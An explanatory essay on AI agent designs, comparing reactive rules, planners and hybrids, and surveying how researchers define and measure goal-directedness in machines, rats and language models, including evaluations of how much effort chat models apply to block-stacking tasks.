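Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, gave the same reply for rules. The count covers arbitrary functions, and the same reasoning would make vision impossible because its inputs include so many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small program can exploit. Nobody needs a plan that assigns unrelated actions to situations that differ in one irrelevant detail, as most random plans would.

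The blocks show what this structure looks like. Call a block settled if it is where the finished tower needs it and every block beneath it is too. Two rules then build a tower of any height:

1. If a clear block belongs directly on a clear, settled block, put it there.
2. Otherwise, take a clear block that is neither settled nor on the table, and put it on the table.

Each block moves at most twice, so the agent can spell "fruitcake" in at most 18 moves from any of the 4.6 million arrangements. The rules stay short because "a block" is a variable that can stand for any of the nine blocks, and because the rules ignore the order of blocks that are only in the way. The program still has to look down a stack to check whether a block is settled, but this takes only a few steps.

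Schoppers (1994) makes the point about variables more generally in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. He estimates that N blocks have about N^N arrangements, while the size of a universal plan for them grows only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million, which overestimates the number of arrangements, and N³ is 729.

Chapman also wrote a program, Blockhead, to solve a harder version of the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies a stack of blocks that it can see, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which can be stacked in about 10^56 orders. Its central system is a circuit of only 152 gates.

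Blockhead uses visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. It moves one marker to the bottom of the stack it is copying and reads the label there. It puts a second marker on a loose block with the same label and moves a third up from that block to check whether anything is on top of it. If so, it moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up one block.

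The markers' positions are Blockhead's memory, so it can act differently on two identical images. Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan excludes this kind of memory. Blockhead is a reflex agent with state but, as Chapman emphasises, no world model. It never represents most of the blocks' arrangement, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way.

The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which does much of the processing. That system was also simulated, and it read the blocks' positions directly instead of working from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution by Nilsson used sensors invented for the fruitcake problem. Chapman argues in defence that almost all of Blockhead's visual operations are useful for other tasks, and that there is evidence for them in human vision. Blockhead is therefore a counterexample to the claim that millions of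 arrangements need millions of rules, but it doesn't show that every task has such convenient structure. Ginsberg's other example was chess, where moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. But neural networks can now play strong chess without an explicit search.

### Compiling goals into circuits

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a more formal way to compile plans in the 1980s. Kaelbling's program Gapps takes a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and turns them into a circuit. A separate perception component keeps track of the world and sends its output to the circuit. The designer can specify in logic what a signal means, for example that the ground is wet whenever a certain wire is on. SRI's mobile robot ran software of this kind and updated its state many times a second.

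The finished robot doesn't handle logical sentences or search for a plan. Its goal is explicit in the compiler's input but not in the program that the robot runs, so the robot would count as a model-based reflex agent under the textbook's definitions. Ginsberg suspected that the perception component could hide the difficulty, since nothing stops it from doing the planning itself and sending the circuit the signal "take action 1 now".

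Compilation moves the computation to an earlier time, but there is a limit to what this can achieve. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, describes universal plans as stored reactions that save time by using more memory. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later analysed this trade-off mathematically. They describe two universal plans that always reach the goal if it is reachable:

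- A decision tree asks about one fact at a time. With 30 true-or-false facts it needs only 30 questions, but it can have more than a billion endpoints.
- A planner works out the shortest plan at every step and performs only the first action. The program is small, but each step can take extremely long.

Jonsson and Backstrom prove that no universal plan can be both small and fast for every planning problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. They construct worlds in which each starting state represents a logical formula, and the agent can reach the goal only if some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes the formula true. With n variables, the agent needs at most 8n³ + 2n steps. A small, fast universal plan would therefore provide a quick test for all such formulas, and computer scientists doubt that such a test exists. The result also applies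 to compiled circuits, whichever compiler produces them.

The planner in the second program has to find the shortest plan, because an agent that replans after every step can otherwise get stuck. Suppose an agent only needs to open a door, but there is also a light that doesn't matter. When the light is on, the planner returns a plan to switch it off and then open the door. When the light is off, the planner returns a plan to switch it on and then open the door. Either plan would open the door, but an agent that performs only the first step and then replans will switch the light on and off forever.

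Finding the shortest plan can be difficult even in simple worlds. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Bart Selman proved in 1994 that, if the same conjecture holds, small universal plans can't always produce the shortest plans for stacking blocks. The two rules for "fruitcake" avoid this problem because they allow unnecessary moves.

### Robots without plans

In the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots at MIT that had no central planner. He connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, and higher layers could override lower ones. His first such robot had one layer for avoiding obstacles, another for wandering, and a third for heading towards distant places.

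A later robot from his group, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. One behaviour drove it towards tables. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped, and the fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. These behaviours didn't need to exchange messages, because each could respond to what the others had done. Herbert would also take a can that someone put between its fingers, although nobody had written a plan for that.

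Chapman and Phil Agre developed a similar approach in software. Their program Pengi controlled a penguin in a video game. The penguin had to avoid bees and could crush them by kicking blocks of ice. Like Blockhead, Pengi used a few visual markers. Oddly Influenced's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain* describes it as playing without any "big picture" of its surroundings. Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) criticised theories that explain human activity as making and carrying out plans that resemble computer programs, because they treat improvisation as a side issue.

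Chapman claims that no planner could survive in Pengi's world, though he doesn't report a test. He also acknowledges that Pengi works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't handle certain kinds of new situations. He thinks that many tasks require plans, but that people use plans flexibly, as reminders of what to do when the right action isn't obvious.

In 1991, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh questioned how far Brooks's approach could go. He accepted that many skills need little or no internal representation, because the immediate surroundings determine the right action. But he argued that other tasks depend on things an agent can't currently sense. People take precautions against future dangers, predict what others will do and follow advice about places they have never seen. Herbert could find a can on a desk, for example, but it had no way to predict that the can's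 owner would be back in five minutes and therefore leave it there.

Vera and Simon argue in *Situated Action* that such systems are thoroughly symbolic, not free of representation as they have been described, and doubt that the systems will extend to complex tasks. Pengi's markers seem to represent something, since each one picks out something relevant to the current activity. Kirsh's objection holds whether or not the markers count as representations, because a marker can only point to something in the image.

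### The best program for a given machine

A planner may find a better action than a reflex agent would, but find it too late. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth point out that there is little use in spending ten minutes working out what the best action was ten minutes ago. In one of their examples, an agent's solution improves as it computes, but the agent is penalized for every moment of delay. It does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess.

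Russell and Devika Subramanian built this into a definition of rationality in 1995. Instead of the best action, they asked for the best program that a given machine can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V is the expected score when program l runs on machine M in environment E, counting everything that happens while the program computes. The program with the highest V, l*, is called bounded optimal. The definition doesn't restrict the program's design, so l* may be a reflex program on one machine and a planner on another.

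Suppose a taxi travels at 15 metres per second and needs about 19 metres to stop once it brakes. A reflex program reacts to an obstacle in 0.1 seconds and always brakes hard. A planner takes one second, but may find a smooth way around. If the obstacle is 25 metres ahead, the reflex taxi stops after about 20 metres. The planning taxi travels 15 metres before it responds, needs about 34 metres to stop, and crashes.

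Now suppose that one obstacle in ten appears at 25 metres and the rest at 60 metres, where there is enough time to plan and change lanes. A smooth lane change scores 10, a hard stop 6 and a crash −1,000. At 25 metres there is no room to change lanes, so the best result is a hard stop.

| Program | Average score if planning takes 1 s | Average score if planning takes 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 6 | 6 |
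| Always plan | −91 | 9.6 |
| Brake if the obstacle is within 35 metres, otherwise plan | 9.6 | 9.6 |

On the slower machine, always braking is much better than always planning, though the planner makes the better choice in nine out of ten cases. A combination of the two is best. If the machine doesn't have enough memory for a planner, always braking is the best of the three programs it can run.

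A bounded-optimal program can be very hard to find, because the designer would have to compare all the programs that fit on the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

### Combining the designs

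The taxi that brakes for near obstacles and plans around distant ones has a hybrid architecture. Ginsberg discusses a similar proposal by Nilsson, in which one of the actions in a table of reactions is "plan". Ginsberg agrees that this avoids his objection, but says it reduces the table to a store of existing plans. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) treats it as common ground that some reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while others mainly store the results of earlier planning.

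Many robot builders of the 1990s settled on three layers, a more general version of the arrangement in Shakey. The bottom layer links sensors to motors and keeps little or no memory. The middle layer keeps a record of what has happened and switches skills such as "follow the corridor" on and off. The top layer predicts the future and makes plans. The layers closely match the simple reflex, model-based reflex and goal-based designs, all running at once. A robot can then avoid a person in the corridor while its planner is still ordering its errands.

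Chapman argued that such hybrids combined the worst features of both approaches, because planning took so much computation and reactive systems were so short-sighted. He was too pessimistic, since three-layer robots did carry out real tasks, though he was writing about the planners of 1989. A hybrid lets the robot stay safe while it plans, which helps when the robot can wait for the plan, but it doesn't make planning easier.

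Near the end of the textbook's third edition, Russell and Norvig write that an agent should use all of the designs, because it needs reflexes for urgent situations and deliberation for planning ahead. They add that the boundary between the two can move, because an agent can compile the results of its deliberation into faster reactions. This is good advice for a taxi, but in the two-square vacuum world with free moves, three rules already achieve the highest possible expected score, and a planner would add only computing time. The slides for *Intelligent Agents* state more cautiously that the type of environment largely determines the design.

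### Other ways to classify agents

Michael Wooldridge, who has written widely on multi-agent systems, divides agent architectures into four kinds by how they reach decisions. Logic-based agents deduce their actions, and reactive agents map situations directly to actions. Belief-desire-intention agents commit to some of their goals and then work out how to achieve them. Layered agents combine several decision processes. Hybrids therefore have their own class, as do agents that commit to goals, although the textbook's diagrams have no box for commitment.

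How committed an agent should be to its plan also depends on the environment. An agent that never reconsiders may pursue something that is no longer worthwhile, while one that reconsiders constantly may hardly act. In simulations from 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that agents that rarely reconsidered did well when the world changed slowly, and that agents that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast.

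The philosopher Daniel Dennett ordered creatures by how they test possible behaviours. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection tests it. Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat those that bring rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in an inner model first, so they can reject a dangerous one without trying it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all language.

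The simple reflex agent resembles Dennett's Darwinian creature and the goal-based agent his Popperian one, but his sequence includes learning as a step, whereas in the textbook learning can improve any design. A reflex agent that learns its rules from rewards is Skinnerian, while a planner with a fixed, handwritten model can test actions in advance without having learned anything. An engineer can therefore build the later abilities without the earlier ones, though Dennett's order may describe how minds evolved.

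*Agent Design Space* describes agents along ten dimensions instead of placing them in a single order. One dimension is the planning horizon, which can be absent, fixed, finite but unknown in advance, or infinite. Others are whether the agent learns, can observe the full state, and allows for its limited computing power. Another is whether the agent represents the world as whole states, as features, or as individuals and relations. This dimension explains much of the dispute over universal plans. Thirty true-or-false features can describe more than a billion states, and relations let one rule cover every block.

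Poole and Mackworth say that designers can consider the dimensions separately but have to combine them to build an agent. Six dimensions (modularity, planning horizon, representation, computational limits, learning and sensing) already allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 combinations. That is too many to teach as a list of designs, but several dimensions describe actual programs more accurately than a single sequence does. Even three simple questions are enough to distinguish programs that the textbook's sequence would group together or leave out.

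| Program | Remembers what it can't see? | Predicts results of actions? | Stored standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule vacuum cleaner | No | No | None |
| Vacuum cleaner that remembers square A | Yes | No | None |
| Taxi with a stored destination and fixed rules | Yes | No | Goal |
| Route planner with a complete, current map | No | Yes | Goal |
| Samuel's checkers program | No | Yes | Scoring formula |
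| Taxi that weighs speed against accidents in traffic | Yes | Yes | Utility function |

Neither the route planner nor the vacuum cleaner that remembers square A is more general than the other. The route planner looks further ahead, but only the vacuum cleaner can handle a square it can't see. The textbook's diagrams form a single sequence because each design keeps the memory of the one before and adds something to it.

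The three questions are not completely independent, since predicting results is pointless if the agent has no standard for comparing them. Two answers to each of the first two questions and three kinds of standard (none, a goal or a utility function) give 12 combinations. Removing the two that predict without a standard leaves ten, and the textbook names four of them.

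## Which designs make an agent goal-directed?

The four block-stacking rules make the same moves as the planner that produced them, but only the planner stores a goal. Whether the rules are also goal-directed depends on the definition of the term, which researchers disagree about. On a mechanism view, a system is goal-directed only if it represents possible outcomes and chooses its actions by comparing them. On an interpretive view, it is goal-directed to the extent that treating it as having a goal helps predict what it does. On a causal view, it is goal-directed when it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

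### Choosing by represented outcomes

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) take the mechanism view. They say an agent must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone decides whether to walk to campus or take the bus by comparing the expected utility of each, given the chance of rain and of a late bus.

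Adlam and colleagues say that the utility-based agent is the textbook design closest to their concept of agency. A goal-based planner would also qualify, because a goal is a utility function with two values. A thermostat, their example of a simple reflex agent, would not. They chose this concept because they wanted to test quantum theories of mind and free will, which try to explain the kind of deliberation people do every day. They don't claim it is the only correct concept of agency.

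Adlam and colleagues identify a physical difference between the designs. To compare walking with taking the bus, an agent has to run its model once for each option, so it needs two copies of the model. The no-cloning theorem rules out any operation that perfectly copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. They conclude that a purely quantum system could not deliberate in their sense, though it could go from input to action exactly in a single calculation, which needs no copy. They also prove that, even with an unlimited supply of identical states, no quantum operation can reliably identify and perform the better of two actions.

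They consider the objection that an agent could just look up the right action in a table. They reply that the table would not only be too large, a familiar problem, but would also be no help with a new goal. They argue that any program that succeeds across many situations must encode how the outcome depends on the action.

This is convincing for a system that has to handle unfamiliar goals, but less so for one with a fixed goal, because a few rules can stack nine blocks correctly from any of 4.6 million arrangements. Those rules specify the right moves, but nobody could work out from them what a different move would do. Adlam and colleagues accept that, outside quantum physics, the difference between modelling and looking up is a matter of degree.

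### Goals that an observer ascribes

Newell (1980) gave an interpretive account in *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Programmers can describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits or its program. Newell proposed adding a level at which the system has only knowledge, goals and possible actions. Behaviour at this level follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer must ascribe to the agent to calculate its behaviour from this principle.

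An observer can predict what an agent will do from its goals and knowledge, without knowing how it works inside. If you know that a colleague wants lunch and knows where the canteen is, you can predict where she will go at noon. But Newell called this method radically incomplete. It does badly at predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. It can also fail when the observer knows everything the agent knows and wants. Newell's example is a short story in which a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One hides a tiger and the other hides her rival, whom he would have to marry. The princess's knowledge and goals don't determine which door she chooses.

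The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar method the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires, works out what a rational system with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the system will do it. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems. But Dennett held that the stance belongs to the observer, while Newell held that computer levels are real features of the world, because only some systems can be described at a given level.

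Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's idea into a statistical comparison in 2018. Their method uses a record of a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that the system is an "agent" pursuing some goal rather than a "device" that only maps inputs to outputs. It initially gives simpler utility functions more weight, and it allows for an agent that occasionally acts at random.

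The taxi in the town with six places shows how this works with a much simpler calculation. An observer initially considers "device" and "agent" equally likely. If the taxi is a device, it has an arbitrary rule for each place, either to take one of the roads there or to stop, which allows 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 sets of rules. If it is an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of six destinations. The observer then sees it make the correct choice for the airport at all six places. The probability of this is 1 in 576 for a device and 1 in 6 for an agent, so the odds are 96 to 1 that it is an agent.

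The same calculation gives different odds for the simpler machines:

- The three-rule vacuum cleaner has four percepts and four actions, which allow 4⁴ = 256 sets of rules. If the observer considers nine goals (each square clean, dirty, or of no interest), the odds are about 28 to 1 in favour of an agent.
- A thermostat that reads "cold" or "warm" and turns the heating on or off has four possible sets of rules. Each corresponds to a goal: a comfortable room, an uncomfortable one, as much heat as possible, or as little as possible. The odds stay at 1 to 1, because naming the goal is no shorter than stating the rule.

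These figures depend on the observer's list of goals, not on what is inside the machine. Even if the taxi were a reflex taxi with six written rules, the odds that it is an agent would still be 96 to 1.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

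MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the action the system takes, n is the number of available actions, and m(d) is the probability that the model m gave to that action. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E averages over the situations it meets and the choices it makes. The models m describe agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence. For each achievable level of expected utility, the model is the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. The formula uses the model that best predicts the system's actions.

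MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes the wrong way also gets 0.69, because avoiding the cheese so reliably is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make such scores negative.

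A thermostat that always makes the right choice gets the same 0.69 per decision as the perfect mouse. For the three-rule vacuum cleaner, let U be the number of clean squares at each step, summed over the run, with both squares dirty at the start. Each of its first three actions (suck, move, suck) is the single best of four options, so together they contribute 3 × ln 4 = 4.16. The remaining 997 steps add nothing because they don't affect the floor. A planner that made the same choices would also get 4.16.

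The score depends heavily on U. If each move loses a point, the three-rule cleaner earns 1,000 points over the run, while a machine choosing actions at random would average about 1,480. The best model of the cleaner is then an agent that tries to lose points. An observer who picked this U would conclude that the cleaner aims to be wasteful, though its designer only left out a rule for stopping.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff, a goal area and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent off course. When the goal area was one square long, the best policy scored 37.8 for its given goal. With three squares it scored 16.8. More policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. When the algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every size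 of goal. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

### A policy that would change

In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined agents causally, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. To tell whether a system is an agent by this definition, an observer has to change what its actions do and see whether its policy adapts, or already know how it would respond to such a change.

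Suppose an installer wires a cooler to the thermostat in place of the heater. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. If the vacuum cleaner's motor runs backwards, so that "suck" blows dirt onto the floor, the vacuum cleaner still follows its three rules and chooses "suck" at every dirty square. A table of actions that a planner computed in advance would also stay the same. An agent that plans while it runs would choose differently, but only once its world model included the change.

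| System | Mechanism view | Interpretive view | Causal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Disputed: it gets the top MEG score per decision, but the goal is no simpler than the rule | No |
| Three-rule vacuum cleaner | No | Yes | No |
| Table computed by a planner | No | Yes, as much as the planner | No, unless the planner recomputes it |
| Planner at work | Yes | Yes | Yes, once its model includes the change |

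The mechanism and causal views agree here, but they can disagree about a reflex agent that learns its rules from rewards. Such an agent would eventually stop blowing dirt around, although it never predicts an outcome. It passes the causal test only if the observer includes its learning element rather than looking only at the finished rules. Similarly, a thermostat and an attentive engineer together form a system that adapts.

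MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal definition depends on how someone draws the model. It requires separate variables for the mechanisms that govern the world, such as the rule that determines where the cheese appears. An observer can describe the same mouse with or without those variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness.

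But the causal view deals better with a problem that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in their own measure, MEG. Suppose the cheese is always in the brightest corner. A mouse that seeks light and a mouse that seeks cheese then behave identically, so both goals get the same score. Moving the cheese into the dark would make the two mice behave differently, but MEG only covers situations in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying MEG to such interventions might help to tell true goals from spurious ones.

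### Does every behaviour maximise something?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it maximised expected utility. Some writers on AI safety inferred from this that a sufficiently intelligent system would have to be goal-directed. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

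Any policy that always gives a definite action can be described as maximising expected utility, even that of a robot that only twitches. If the utility function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises its expected utility by twitching. Its preferences are perfectly coherent, yet nobody would say that it is pursuing anything. Coherence alone therefore can't distinguish a dangerous planner from a twitching robot, so an argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed needs a further premise.

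Newell noted a version of the problem in a 1980 footnote. He wrote that one can always posit preferences that directly specify every choice, but that this "actually abandons the enterprise", because the preferences no longer connect actions to goals through knowledge of the world.

The strongest reply is to restrict which utility functions count. MacDermott and colleagues define utility over chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, finds the cheese half the time. No utility function over getting cheese predicts its behaviour better than chance, so its goal-directedness score is 0. The score rises to 0.69 if the utility function may refer to the direction the mouse moves. Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions. Shah's function has to contain the whole policy, so it is no shorter than a list of the robot's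 rules, while "get to the airport" replaces six rules with one destination.

This reply makes "goal-directed" a meaningful description again, because some systems don't qualify. It doesn't support the inference that Shah attacked, because the observer adds the restriction, which the theorem doesn't imply. Someone who expects advanced AI to have simple goals about the outside world still has to give a reason, for example that developers train systems to achieve such goals.

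It is also hard to choose the variables without already having a goal in mind. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 again if the observer measures where it ends up, although its position isn't an action. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because any deterministic policy gets the top score for its own actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. That seems too strong for MEG, which gives a definite answer once someone has fixed the variables, though two observers who choose different variables can get different answers about the same mouse and both be right.

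### Rats, levers and habits

Psychologists can test for goals without settling these definitions. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and made one group averse to the pellets it had worked for, by following those pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They made another group averse to the free pellets. Finally, they gave all the rats the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

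The rats that had become averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. General illness can't explain this, since both groups had been ill. Pressing produced no food in the final test, so the averse rats couldn't have learned during it that pressing now led to a bad taste. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces these pellets, and that these pellets are now unpleasant.

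Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after they acquired an aversion to the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats with no aversion. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit, though during training both would have looked like a rat pressing a lever for food.

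In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the difference in terms of reinforcement learning. Suppose a program learns that pressing the lever is worth 1 point, and the pellets' value then drops from 1 to −1. A model-based program predicts that pressing leads to a pellet, looks up the pellet's new value and stops. A model-free program has stored only the value of pressing, which stays at 1 until the program presses again and receives the result.

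Long training doesn't always produce habits. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits in people through extra practice had failed. These failures weaken the claim that repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, but the outcome-devaluation test still shows whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome.

The test needs care with simple machines. If a thermostat's dial is turned from 20 degrees to 17, it immediately stops heating a room that is at 18. Like the lightly trained rats, it seems to have responded to a change in its goal. But the dial is part of its rule, "heat if the room is below the set point", and the thermostat has no separate information about what heating does. If a cooler is connected in place of the heater, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is too cold. Psychologists have a similar second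 test for rats, in which they deliver food just as often whether or not the rat presses and check whether it presses less. A planner should pass both tests once its goal and its model are up to date.

### Do language models try as hard as they can?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They object that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with performance, so that a weak system which does its best looks less goal-directed than a strong one that doesn't bother. Their own measure corrects for ability:

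GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A GD of 1 means the model does everything it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If random choices build a tower of 15 cm, the model builds one of 16.5 cm, and its abilities would allow 17.5 cm, its GD is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A working thermostat scores 1 by this definition, since it never does less than it can. GD therefore measures effort towards a given goal, but not whether the system represents that goal.

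The hard part is finding out what a model could do, so Everitt and colleagues divided each task into smaller ones and tested these separately. In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements reduces the typical error for an 8 cm block from 0.8 cm to about 0.27 cm.

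In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors and then simulated 10,000 towers in which it chose blocks using equally accurate estimates. If the real towers were shorter than the simulated ones, the model had not used its full ability to measure.

Three other tasks tested different kinds of effort. In the first, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear as a distraction. The third also required it to measure the blocks first. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

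Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and continued without repeating the measurements, although its output included a statement that it should probably measure them several times. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, larger than any of the blocks could be.

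The more able models did not consistently use more of their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their goal-directedness (GD) scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not come close to its full ability.

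Something other than a lack of effort could explain the gap. A model might not see how the smaller tasks fit together, though judging from the logs, it nearly always did. The researchers tested whether longer conversations made the models worse and found that this did not explain the drop. They acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early could be diligently pursuing a different goal. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The scores therefore describe ordinary chat models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about the agents that developers have released since.

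### Keys without doors

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid. The model could see the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Compared with the shortest routes, it made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

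Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully override this association.

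The result resembles the habits of the heavily trained rats, but the experiment wasn't a devaluation test, because nobody first gave the key a value and then took it away. The effect was also small. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without a door, and 97.2% of its moves were correct. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

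Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether a system is goal-directed, because an agent with a mistaken picture of the world can pursue its goal sensibly and still go the wrong way. They studied a model moving through a grid, and trained a small network to reconstruct from its internal activity where it placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches could be due to chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. The reconstructions were also blurred, and changing the model's internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change its moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model used such a map to choose its moves.

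## Can a trained network plan when nobody built a planner into it?

The textbook sorts programs by their parts, which is easy when somebody wrote those parts. For example, a designer can point to the line of a taxi's program that stores the destination. A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of calculations, using millions or billions of weights that a training algorithm has set. None of those weights has a label such as "goal" or "world model", so researchers have to search the network to find out whether training has produced a planner.

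One way to test for planning is to look for a plan in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict something such as a later move from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, unless the probe computed the answer itself. Training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights helps to rule that out. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the map reconstructed from GPT-OSS-20B's activations did not establish how the model chose its moves.

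Changing the activations is therefore a stronger test. If researchers alter the supposed plan and the system then carries out the altered version, the plan was probably guiding its behaviour. The remaining approach, which doesn't require looking inside the system, is to prove that no system could perform so well without certain information. Such a proof covers every possible design, but it doesn't show how the system uses that information.

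### Chess without search

Ginsberg used chess as an example of a task too irregular for a small set of rules, and chess engines have traditionally searched through possible continuations instead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play without this search.

They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, allowing 50 milliseconds per estimate. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take Stockfish about 24 years to make one at a time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. Their largest network has 270 million weights. To play, a short program has the network score each legal move and picks the one with the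 highest score.

| Player | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It can't have memorised most of the puzzle answers, because only 1.33% of the positions were in its training data.

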